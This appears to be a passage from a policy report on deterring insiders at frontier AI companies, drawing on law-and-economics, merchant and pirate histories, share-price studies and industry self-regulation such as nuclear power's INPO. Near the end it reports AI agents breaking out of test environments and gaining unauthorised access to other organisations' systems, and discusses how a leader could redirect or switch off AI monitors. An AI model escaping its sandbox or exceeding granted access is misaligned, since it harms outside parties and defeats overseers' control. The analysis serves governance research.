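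In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort and charge AI companies in advance. A company would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size, and the fee would depend on how dangerous experts thought such models were. The experts would include people from the companies, who know most about the risks but would want to understate them. Trout would pay experts more for answers that turned out to be more common than the other experts had predicted, a method that rewards honesty as long as most of the others are honest. He also suggests ignoring answers from a company's own people when setting its fee.

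For the company in the example, a fair fee to cover the unpaid $450 billion would be $9 billion without the controls and $4.5 billion with them. It would therefore adopt them, provided that doing so lowered the fee. The fees that American nuclear operators paid for a similar government guarantee depended on each plant's power output, so running a plant more carefully did not reduce them. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training. A company could not lower that fee by taking away its chief executive's ability to override insider controls, unless the fee also reflected those controls. Outside experts might also not know who could override them.

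It may be simpler to penalise a company for lacking the controls, whether or not any harm follows. Shavell's 2003 chapters show that such a penalty needs to equal only the *expected* harm, so the wrongdoer needs far less money to pay it. If operating without the controls adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion loss, the right penalty is $5 billion, which a $50 billion company can pay. However, the state would have to estimate the risk in advance, and it would need inspectors to find the missing controls because no disaster would reveal them.

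### When success brings impunity

These remedies all assume that a working state will collect the money, which may not be true if an insider uses a decisive technology to seize power. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes wrongdoers who cannot pay from those who escape being caught, two groups that earlier writers tended to treat as one. Prison can punish wrongdoers who cannot pay, because it takes something other than money. It cannot punish those who escape, and an insider who had taken over the government would have escaped completely.

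Such an insider can be punished only if the attempt fails. Let *q* be the chance that it succeeds, *V* what success is worth to the insider, and *S* the value they place on avoiding the punishment. Even if the state catches everyone whose attempt fails, it deters the insider only if

(1 − *q*) × *S* ≥ *q* × *V*.

Suppose success is worth $10 billion to the insider and they dread life imprisonment as much as losing $1 billion. The threat of prison deters them if they think their chance of success is below about 9%. At 10%, the expected gain is $1 billion and the expected punishment only $900 million, so they try. If success is worth $100 billion, the threat deters them only if they think their chance is below about 1%. The state can't easily raise the punishment, since a life sentence is the most that many countries impose.

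Criminal punishment is therefore limited too, though its limit is higher than that of damages. Insider controls help by lowering the chance of success, *q*, which reduces the expected gain and makes punishment more likely. If controls cut *q* in the first case from 10% to 5%, the expected gain falls to $500 million and the expected punishment rises to $950 million, so the same life sentence now deters the insider.

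The law can also punish people before they do harm. Shavell's 1985 article notes that criminal law treats attempts more leniently than crimes that do harm, and finds no support for this in deterrence theory. The leniency makes even less sense for a seizure of power, because only failed attempts will ever reach a court. Some people would go ahead whatever the penalty. Shavell's 2003 chapters conclude that punishing someone known to be undeterrable has no deterrent effect, but arresting them during their preparations would still stop them.

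Prison may be a better deterrent for accomplices, who usually have less to gain. Suppose a chief executive promises an engineer $50 million to disable the monitoring software, and the engineer dreads the likely prison sentence as much as losing $50 million. By the same formula, the engineer will refuse unless they think the plot has a better than even chance of succeeding.

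## Histories of communities that enforced their own rules

Economic models show that private penalties can keep people honest under certain assumptions. Legal scholars and economists have also looked for real communities that kept their members honest this way. The best-known cases are Californian ranchers, diamond and cotton traders, medieval merchants and pirates.

### Ranchers in Shasta County

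In the early 1980s the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied a rural part of northern California where cattle often stray onto neighbours' land. His article *Of Coase & Cattle* (1986), later part of his book *Order without Law* (1991), drew on 73 interviews and local court files. By law, the owner of a stray animal had to pay for the damage in areas the county had designated "closed range", but usually not in "open range". Ellickson found that the designation made no difference to how neighbours settled their disputes. Almost everyone thought owners were responsible for their animals, whatever the law said.

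Victims put up with small losses and kept a rough mental tally of who owed whom, expecting it to balance over the years. One man lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to a rancher's cattle and turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt.

When an owner let the tally get too far out of balance, the neighbours gossiped about him. If that failed, they might drive his cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. Some complained to county officials, and a very few hired a lawyer. Killing a neighbour's cattle is a crime in California, but six landowners readily told Ellickson that they had threatened it, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing animals. One rancher told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a bull that kept coming onto his land, and the official replied that he "would have deaf ears". This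 private order rested partly on violence that the state chose to ignore, and AI companies cannot count on the state to do the same for them.

It also failed against the person who most needed restraining, Frank Ellis, who ran a large ranch, let his herds roam and did not care what his neighbours said about him. They reported him to the county cattlemen's association, expecting him to care about other ranchers' opinions, but he didn't. The association's president did not consider Ellis's ten years in the county a long time. One neighbour eventually sued him and settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid. A county supervisor warned Ellis that he would support closing the range unless Ellis built three miles of fence.

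Ellickson writes that the county's residents settled their disputes "beyond that shadow" of the law. This seems right for people who wanted to be good neighbours, but they needed the court and the county government to deal with Ellis. The review essay *Beastly Neighbors* points out that *Order without Law* itself sometimes suggests that law affects informal order. An engineer willing to sell model weights is probably more like Ellis than like Ellis's neighbours.

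### Diamond dealers and cotton merchants

Diamond dealers carry small, valuable stones and often sell them on credit, so they have many chances to cheat. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members, policed the trade. A handshake and a traditional Jewish blessing made a binding contract. Members agreed in advance to take disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel anyone who went to court instead. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, but only 30 to 40 reached a judgment.

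The arbitrators kept a judgment secret as long as the loser paid promptly. If the loser hadn't paid after ten working days, the club posted their photograph on its premises and informed diamond exchanges around the world. Milgrom, North and Weingast's imaginary judge makes much the same threat. The arbitrators could also order more than compensation. They made one dealer who had wrongly accused another of theft apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

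Diamond dealers' clubs suspended members more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer had little left to lose and might sue the club. Although the trade was famous for trust, dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly because a big enough stone could be worth more to a cheat than a good reputation.

Powerful institutions backed the club. New York courts held members to their promise to arbitrate and would enforce an award, although winners rarely needed to ask them to. A rabbinical court could ban an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community. De Beers, which controlled 80–85% of the world's rough diamonds, gave a better selection to dealers who followed its rules.

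Even so, the club could not drive out a member whom other traders wanted to deal with. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in the press but really, according to Bernstein, because members opposed the price list he published. He went to court, and the club readmitted him under a settlement. By the time Bernstein wrote, Rapaport's list was an established part of the trade and he was one of the club's arbitrators. She concludes that the industry's norms work only when they capture information that the market values. This is discouraging for insider controls, because a chief executive who bypassed them might still be an excellent business partner.

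American cotton merchants have had a private legal system since the mid-1800s, according to Bernstein (2001). Their arbitrators, unlike those in the diamond trade, give written reasons, so merchants can learn what counts as a breach. The punishments are mild. Bernstein found that a merchant who feels cheated tries to settle first and may then go to arbitration, stop dealing with the other side for a while or spread a little gossip before going back to normal business. Forgiveness makes sense when breaches are small and both sides will trade again next season, but it would not help an AI company whose model weights had already gone to a foreign government.

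Diamond merchants have since come to trust one another less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration, Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes several pressures on the old networks: low-paid workers in India displaced Western merchants, consumers demanded more scrutiny of a secretive business, and De Beers began selling directly to the public. Changes like these give a dealer less future business to lose by cheating.

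The National reported that some banks asked diamond firms for more collateral after a large bank fraud in India. A former head of an Indian trade body said the business was based entirely on trust and that the trust had gone. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Manhattan dealer with swapping other dealers' diamonds for laboratory-grown fakes while pretending to weigh them. He already had a history of gemstone fraud, according to Fortune's *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers* (2024). If the charges are true, his record did not stop reputable dealers from bringing him their stones, although one case can't show how often this happens.

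### Did the Maghribi traders use courts?

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who sent goods abroad needed an agent there, and the agent could pocket some of the proceeds. The economist Avner Greif argued that if an agent cheated one Maghribi, all the others would refuse to hire him, even those he had never worked for. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) contrasts the Maghribis with the traders of Genoa, who relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent.

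Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account, arguing that none of the examples scholars have offered shows that such a coalition existed. They found that Maghribi traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and that only some of them belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally.

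Greif had already replied to an earlier version in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He objected that his critics kept citing legal actions unrelated to trade, and argued that courts played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest. He also thinks his critics have retreated. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his own summary of the dispute, he quotes them as accepting in their 2012 article that "no sensible conclusions" are possible about how much the legal system mattered to these relationships. In that article, the critics still maintained that the traders turned to the law as a last resort.

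Both sides now accept that reputation helped deter cheating, but they disagree about how much it helped and whether the whole group punished cheats together. The Maghribis may well have needed courts less than the Genoese did, but they are weak evidence that reputation can replace courts altogether.

### Pirates who could dismiss their captain

Ranchers and merchants mostly policed one another. In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson studied how pirate crews in the early eighteenth century restrained their leaders. Pirates are an unusually clean test of private enforcement because they could not rely on courts, which were more likely to hang them than to enforce their contracts.

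Many pirates had served on merchant ships, where a captain could cut rations, withhold wages and beat sailors with the law on his side. On their own ships they elected the captain and could vote him out. His orders were final during a chase or a battle. At other times an elected quartermaster controlled the food, divided the plunder and punished minor offences. Crews also agreed to written articles, which set out each man's share and the penalties for breaking the rules. Under Bartholomew Roberts's articles, the captain received two shares to an ordinary sailor's one, and the penalty for defrauding the crew was marooning. When Charles Vane declined to attack a French warship in 1718, his crew voted him out and made his quartermaster captain.

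Leeson attributes the difference to ownership. The owners of a merchant ship stayed on land and needed a powerful captain to stop the crew from stealing the ship or its cargo. Pirates had stolen their ship and owned it jointly, so they had no absent owners to protect and could limit the captain's power. AI companies are closer to merchant ships. Their chief executives answer to investors through a board, and staff who refused a chief executive access to the company's systems could face dismissal and a lawsuit.

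A company could still copy the pirates' division of powers. Someone the chief executive cannot dismiss could control access to the weights and logs, as the quartermaster controlled the stores. But a pirate captain obeyed the vote because he could not sail or fight without his crew, who were armed and far outnumbered him. Davidson warned that AI agents could free a chief executive from depending on employees in this way.

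The pirates' rules did not protect the people they robbed. Sharing plunder fairly probably made a crew better at taking it, and its victims had to rely on navies and the threat of hanging for protection.

### Testing AI companies against the conditions

These histories suggest six conditions that help private enforcement. The group is small and stable, its members expect to keep dealing with one another, and news of cheating reaches everyone. The others lose little by excluding a cheat. Cheating mainly harms members, so they have a reason to punish it, and no member can gain more by cheating once than by continuing to deal with the others.

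The list comes from a biased sample. *Norms & Law* (2012) observes that research on private legal systems consists mainly of case studies of industry groups. A trade whose private courts collapsed after five years leaves little to study. If ten trades had adopted the diamond dealers' rules and nine had failed, the literature might look much as it does now. The cases therefore show that private enforcement can work, but not how often it does, even where all six conditions hold. Richman's account of a system in decline is valuable partly because such accounts are rare.

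Frontier AI developers form a small group, and people move between them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, had also worked at OpenAI. Amanda Askell worked at both companies too. Two careers cannot show how common such moves are. These moves help to spread reputations, but they also let a dismissed insider find work at another developer.

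The group may not be stable for long. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028. An engineer who believes this would expect dealings with colleagues to end soon, whereas the ranchers expected to be neighbours for decades.

News of misconduct spreads less easily between AI companies than between diamond exchanges. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose only voluntarily and sporadically how much work they have handed to AI agents, and that each uses its own measures. When a company does disclose a problem, others can check for it in their own systems. After OpenAI revealed in 2026 that its agents had broken out of their test environments, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents,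 and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But companies have less reason to publicise the misconduct of a named employee, let alone a chief executive, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can share a blacklist.

An AI company can exclude one engineer fairly easily by hiring a replacement, but its business partners would find it much harder to cut off the whole company. Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, and many of the commitments run for years. A supplier that stopped dealing with Anthropic over weak insider controls could lose an enormous amount of business. Other AI companies have even less leverage than suppliers. The main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum,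 can expel only its members, and the four American companies that founded it in 2023 did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

Much of the harm from insiders at AI companies would fall on outsiders. In Shasta County, the person whose hay the cattle ate also gossiped about the cattle's owner. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. No human insider directed these steps, so the incident is only indirect evidence about insiders, but it shows that a failure inside one company can injure people who have no say in its rules.

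The comparison with AI companies is probably weakest on how much an insider could gain. A diamond dealer could remove the temptation of an exceptional stone by sending it to auction, but a company can't remove the temptation of decisive technology as easily because its staff need to work on it every day. The nearest equivalent is to split access to the technology.

Some of the conditions hold for ordinary staff. A researcher caught stealing would probably lose their job and the trust of a small profession, which may be enough to prevent small breaches by people who want to stay in it. The conditions fit chief executives and whole companies less well, because fewer people can exclude them without hurting themselves and more of the harm falls on outsiders. Pirate crews did restrain their leaders, but they relied on votes backed by weapons.

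### When colleagues are AI agents

All these communities relied on people noticing what others did. AI agents are now taking over much of the work that would let an employee notice something wrong at an AI company. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development that month, up from under 1% in February.

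Review is moving to AI as well. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week, and human staff read about 50. People still set the direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. An employee may therefore know what the company has decided without seeing much of how the agents carry it out.

This doesn't have to make misconduct easier to hide. Good monitoring could expose breaches by staff more reliably than their colleagues would. A monitoring system can read far more records than any colleague could, and personal loyalty would not stop it from reporting people, as it stopped the Princeton students from reporting one another.

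An AI model is a less reliable check on whoever controls it. A chief executive could change its instructions, restrict what it sees or switch it off. Anthropic's published rules forbid its models to resist being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for the machine but ask who has the power to shut it down. Replacing staff with many copies of one model may also remove the variety that made a crew hard to control. Eighty sailors might react to an order in eighty different ways, but copies with the same training and instructions will tend to react alike, so a leader who can get one copy to cooperate can probably get the rest to do so too.

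Some human staff still object in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he kept his job. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who challenged each important decision and to give the challengers' names only to an independent supervisor. They compare the protection that objectors need to that of workers on a Toyota assembly line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop production without being punished. An AI company could give its AI agents a similar cord, but it would restrain the chief executive only if the alarm reached someone the chief executive could not overrule.

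## Statistical studies of reputational penalties

When news of misconduct breaks, investors estimate what it will cost the company, and its market value falls by roughly that amount. Since the 1980s, economists have used these falls to measure how much of the punishment comes from courts and regulators, and how much from customers, lenders and suppliers who no longer trust the company. The split between the two depends mostly on who was harmed.

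### How an event study works

An *event study* measures how far a share price moved because of one piece of news. Researchers first need to know what the shares would have done anyway. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used a standard method. They took the 260 trading days before each announcement and estimated how the company's shares normally moved with the market. The *abnormal return* on any day is then

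*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares that day, *M* is the return on the whole market, *α* is the shares' usual daily drift and *β* is how strongly they follow the market. Adding up the abnormal returns for the few days around the news gives its total effect.

Some of that effect is simply the expected cost of fines and compensation, so researchers subtract it:

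reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − fines − compensation.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in line with the market. On the day the news breaks, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 6%. The abnormal fall is 5%, or $500 million. If the company has to pay $100 million in fines and compensation, the other $400 million is the reputational loss.

Because this figure is a remainder, it includes every cost that the researchers did not subtract. For example, a company under investigation may have to install new controls, and its managers lose time to the inquiry. Some of the "reputational" loss would therefore occur even if every customer stayed.

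### False accounts

The largest losses follow false accounting. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 cases in which US authorities took action over false accounting between 1978 and 2002. In the 384 cases with enough data, companies lost an average of 38% of their value, after adjusting for market movements.

Estimating the reputational loss from false accounts requires one more subtraction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. If a company invents $10 million of assets and investors value each dollar of assets at $1.50, exposure should take $15 million off its value even if its reputation is unharmed. These corrections made up about a quarter of the total loss, and legal penalties about 9%. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, roughly 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had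 inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

Some of these cases resemble breaches of insider controls. US law requires listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls and forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent them. Of the 585 cases, 186 included a charge of circumvention. So investors can punish a company severely when its own people bypass its controls. But accounting controls protect investors, who set the share price.

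Karpoff and colleagues also found that lost reputation made up a larger share of the total at companies that spent money on research and development, though the statistical evidence is only moderate. They reason that such companies depend on promises that are hard to write into a contract. AI companies fit that description well.

These figures do not show whether reputation works without the state, because every company in the sample faced federal enforcement. Investors did react before the regulator announced anything. The share price fell by 25% in a day on average after the first public sign of trouble, most often the company's own admission of an accounting irregularity, and by about 10% after the regulator's first announcement. But companies made those admissions under laws that require accurate accounts, and investors knew that officials might take action.

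### Pollution

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell by about as much as their legal penalties would explain, which left little sign of a separate reputational penalty. People who live downstream of a leaking factory are often not its customers, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reports on a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. First reports of an allegation cut the company's value by 1.69% on average. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but the shares fell by only 0.62%. When the researchers excluded cases first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shares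 fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of harm made no difference.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty. Wehrly had worked on the original study, so this was not a fully independent check.

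Flammer (2013) partly challenges this. Using *Wall Street Journal* reports on American companies, she found that investors reacted more harshly to environmental harm as the decades passed. This may be a reputational effect, if customers now care more about pollution, or investors may just expect heavier penalties.

### A cleaner test in Britain

Reputational penalties are hard to measure in American cases because the news comes out in pieces. The average false-accounting case lasted more than 50 months. In Britain, financial regulators used to say nothing until an investigation was over, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Investors rarely sued afterwards.

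Armour and colleagues examined 341 such announcements from 2001 to 2011. They excluded those about individuals or unlisted companies, and those where the news had leaked or something else had happened to the company at the same time. They divided the remaining 40 cases by who had suffered.

| Who was harmed | Cases | Change in company's value | Fines and compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
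| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None |

The same bank could fall into both groups. In 2003 the regulator fined Bank of Scotland £750,000 for mishandling savings schemes and putting 30,000 customers at risk of losing money, which counts as harm to customers. A year later it fined the bank £1.25 million for breaking money-laundering rules, which counts as harm to outsiders.

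Armour and colleagues found that share prices fell no further where the misconduct had clearly raised profits, such as selling people unsuitable investments, than in other cases. This counts against the alternative explanation that shares fell because the company had to give up a profitable abuse.

Fourteen cases is a small sample and share prices are noisy, so a true loss of 1% of a company's value could easily have gone unnoticed in the outsider group. Still, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers put most of the excluded cases back in. The pattern also agrees with the American work on pollution. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that regulators should set much larger fines for harm to outsiders, because companies otherwise lose so little from it.

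### Where an insider's harm would fall

The reputational penalty for a breach at an AI company would depend on whom the breach harmed. If an engineer leaked customers' confidential data, customers would have an obvious reason to leave, and the British researchers counted failures to protect such data as harm to customers. If the engineer instead copied the model weights for a foreign government, the company would lose a valuable secret, but its customers might get the same service as before. If a chief executive misused a model, most of the victims would not be customers either.

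Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). A loss of 2.31%, the British average for wronging customers or investors, would come to about $35 billion. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since larger companies in the British sample tended to lose a smaller share of their value. Even a smaller loss would give the company a strong reason to protect its customers' data, but the British average for wronging outsiders gives it no comparable reason to restrain its chief executive.

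A catastrophe is very different from a breach of money-laundering rules, though. If an insider's act killed thousands of people, the company's share price would surely collapse. Customers might leave in disgust or because they feared they would be next. But much of the collapse would come from investors expecting lawsuits, criminal charges or a forced shutdown, all of which depend on the state.

### What happens to the people responsible

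A falling share price punishes all shareholders, most of whom did nothing wrong. In a companion study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed the 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for false accounts between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and employers had openly fired most of them. Many also lost money on their shares, paid fines or faced limits on where they could work. The state went further with 28% of the group, who faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences averaging 4.3 years.

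Companies get rid of senior people, at least once the authorities have named them. But managers were more likely to go when their misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. Both conditions may be absent when a chief executive bypasses insider controls. Shareholders may lose little if the harm falls on outsiders, and a chief executive who can override the controls may also have weakened the board. The figures may also overstate the consequences in more recent years. CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting trade publication, says the consequences of false reporting eased after 2003.

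Financial advisers are a closer match for ordinary staff. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses a database of all advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the figure was over 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

About half of financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in financial services again within a year. If the other half stayed in their jobs, nearly three-quarters of the offenders were still in the industry a year later. Those who moved went to less reputable firms and took a pay cut of about 10%, according to NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisers. For an AI engineer earning $1 million a year, a 10% cut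 would be $100,000, a weak deterrent by the earlier calculation.

The firms that hired these advisers tended to have more misconduct on their own records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms use a clean reputation to attract customers who know what to look for, while others specialise in customers who don't. A firm would lose little business from a bad reputation among informed customers if it had enough uninformed ones. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education.

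Frontier AI companies might be stricter, because there are fewer of them and a company that hired a known thief would put its own secrets at risk. But skilled researchers are scarce, and a rival might still hire someone whose breach harmed only outsiders.

### Undetected misconduct and short share records

All these studies cover only misconduct that somebody discovered. To estimate how much they missed, Karpoff, Lee and Martin compared their 585 accounting cases with the 1,455 corrections that companies made to their published accounts over the same years. On the crude assumption that every correction was a sign of misconduct, the authorities caught about 40% of offenders. If half the corrections were innocent, they caught about 80%. But a company whose fraud nobody noticed had no reason to correct its accounts, so it appears in neither count, and the true rate could be far lower.

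How well these losses deter fraud depends on the chance of exposure. On average, an exposed company lost $3.07 in penalties and reputation for each dollar by which it had inflated its value. If it could turn that dollar into cash before anyone found out, perhaps by selling new shares, the fraud would be profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure was below about a third. Secret tampering with an AI model might be harder to discover than false accounts, which have to pass an auditor.

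Even the detected cases are hard to study. In *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014) checked four popular databases of financial misconduct for biases by comparing them with 1,099 cases they had assembled by hand. Researchers who take an event's date from such a database may measure the share price on the wrong day and miss part of its fall.

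There is hardly any record to study for AI companies themselves. Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A researcher who wanted 260 days of normal trading before an event could study only events from about December 2027 onward. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded for much longer, but Alphabet's share price also reflects its search, advertising and cloud businesses, which could hide the effect of a scandal at the AI laboratory.

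The listing brings Anthropic under the American rule against knowingly circumventing internal accounting controls. A chief executive who falsified the company's accounts could face charges under it. The rule may not cover bypassing the controls on model weights, because it was written for accounting.

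## The record of industry bodies

When a breach harms outsiders, investors and customers may barely punish the company. Its competitors can have a stronger motive to act, because one company's disaster may turn the public against all of them. For this reason, several industries have set up bodies to police their members. The bodies differ most in what happens to a member who ignores them, which ranges from almost nothing to a closed plant or a ruined career.

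### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards the utilities realised that the worst-run plant in the country could end the business for everyone, hence the book's title.

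The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. A team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for a single inspection, never at their own company. The team spent two weeks on site, watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant's staff found and corrected their own mistakes. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its reports did not follow a checklist.

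INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that the plant had to shut down. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a conference held most Novembers, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honour that a former industry executive compared to an Academy Award. The commission writes that the meeting was not intended to shame anyone, but it must have been uncomfortable, since one chief executive described having "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

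If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO may finally suspend its membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) says that every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member continuously, so INPO has apparently never suspended one. A utility that left could lose its property insurance.

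INPO's reputation for toughness dates from a case in which it had help from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections, held meetings and sent letters, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

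Peach Bottom helps explain why Rees, who admired INPO, thought the NRC was essential to INPO's success. INPO found the problems and had the expertise to reject a bad recovery plan, but the plant's managers withstood its criticism for more than two years, until the NRC closed the plant.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain the leaders of AI companies, because top leaders lost their jobs. INPO also evaluates utilities' head offices. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that the NRC does not typically get into corporate performance. INPO can therefore judge leaders whom the state tends to leave alone, while the state supplies a threat that INPO lacks. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but if it learns that a plant has broken federal rules without reporting it, it makes sure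 the NRC finds out.

American nuclear plants now have fewer emergency shutdowns and expose workers to less radiation than in the 1980s. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, count INPO's monitoring and incentives among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. It is hard to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's because every plant has answered to both.

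INPO has also missed problems at some plants. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer, pointed to a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and to shutdowns of more than a year there and at the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so any plant that breaks the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's. Lochbaum argued that effective enforcement by INPO would have corrected these plants earlier. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation in his slides as "not perfect and not sufficient".

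In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC, the regulator that backs INPO, to revise its regulations wholesale, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Place told Gallier that INPO's work with the NRC had not changed since. If the new rules turn out much weaker, the nuclear industry will show how well INPO can manage with less regulatory backing.

### Chemicals

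The chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, a year after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it a few years later and required its members to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The association could expel a company that broke the codes, but for years it relied mainly on members to assess themselves.

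King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and found that members improved more slowly than other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They concluded that a programme without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want a good reputation without doing the work.

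However, companies choose whether to join, and the dirtiest may have the most to gain from a better image. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to allow for this. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the characteristics of the owner's other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They found that between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

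In a companion study of the same years, the same two economists found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%, or by roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants. It cut accidents linked to breaches of the programme's codes by proportionally even more.

The difference is most likely due to who is harmed. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its plant and bring bad publicity to the whole industry. Routine pollution harms people who live nearby, few of whom could identify the company responsible. Other companies also have more reason to complain about a member's accidents than about its pollution. The commission cites research finding that Responsible Care worked less through the threat of expulsion than through executives of leading companies pressing laggards at industry meetings.

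Theft of model weights is more like an accident, because it also hurts the company, while a chief executive's misuse of a model could be more like pollution. A voluntary AI programme modelled on Responsible Care might therefore improve controls on staff but do little about leaders. All three studies end before the association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, so they don't show how well a stricter version would work.

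### When the state defers to the industry

The American Petroleum Institute had plenty of expertise in offshore oil, but the government relied on it too much. The institute wrote technical standards, and the Department of the Interior adopted many of them as federal regulations. The institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout that the institute's safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. At the time of the blowout, no meaningful federal rules covered cementing a well or testing the cement.

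From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blames differences in safety culture and regulation. The Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea differ in other ways too, but the comparison at least shows that a company that is careful in one place may not be careful everywhere.

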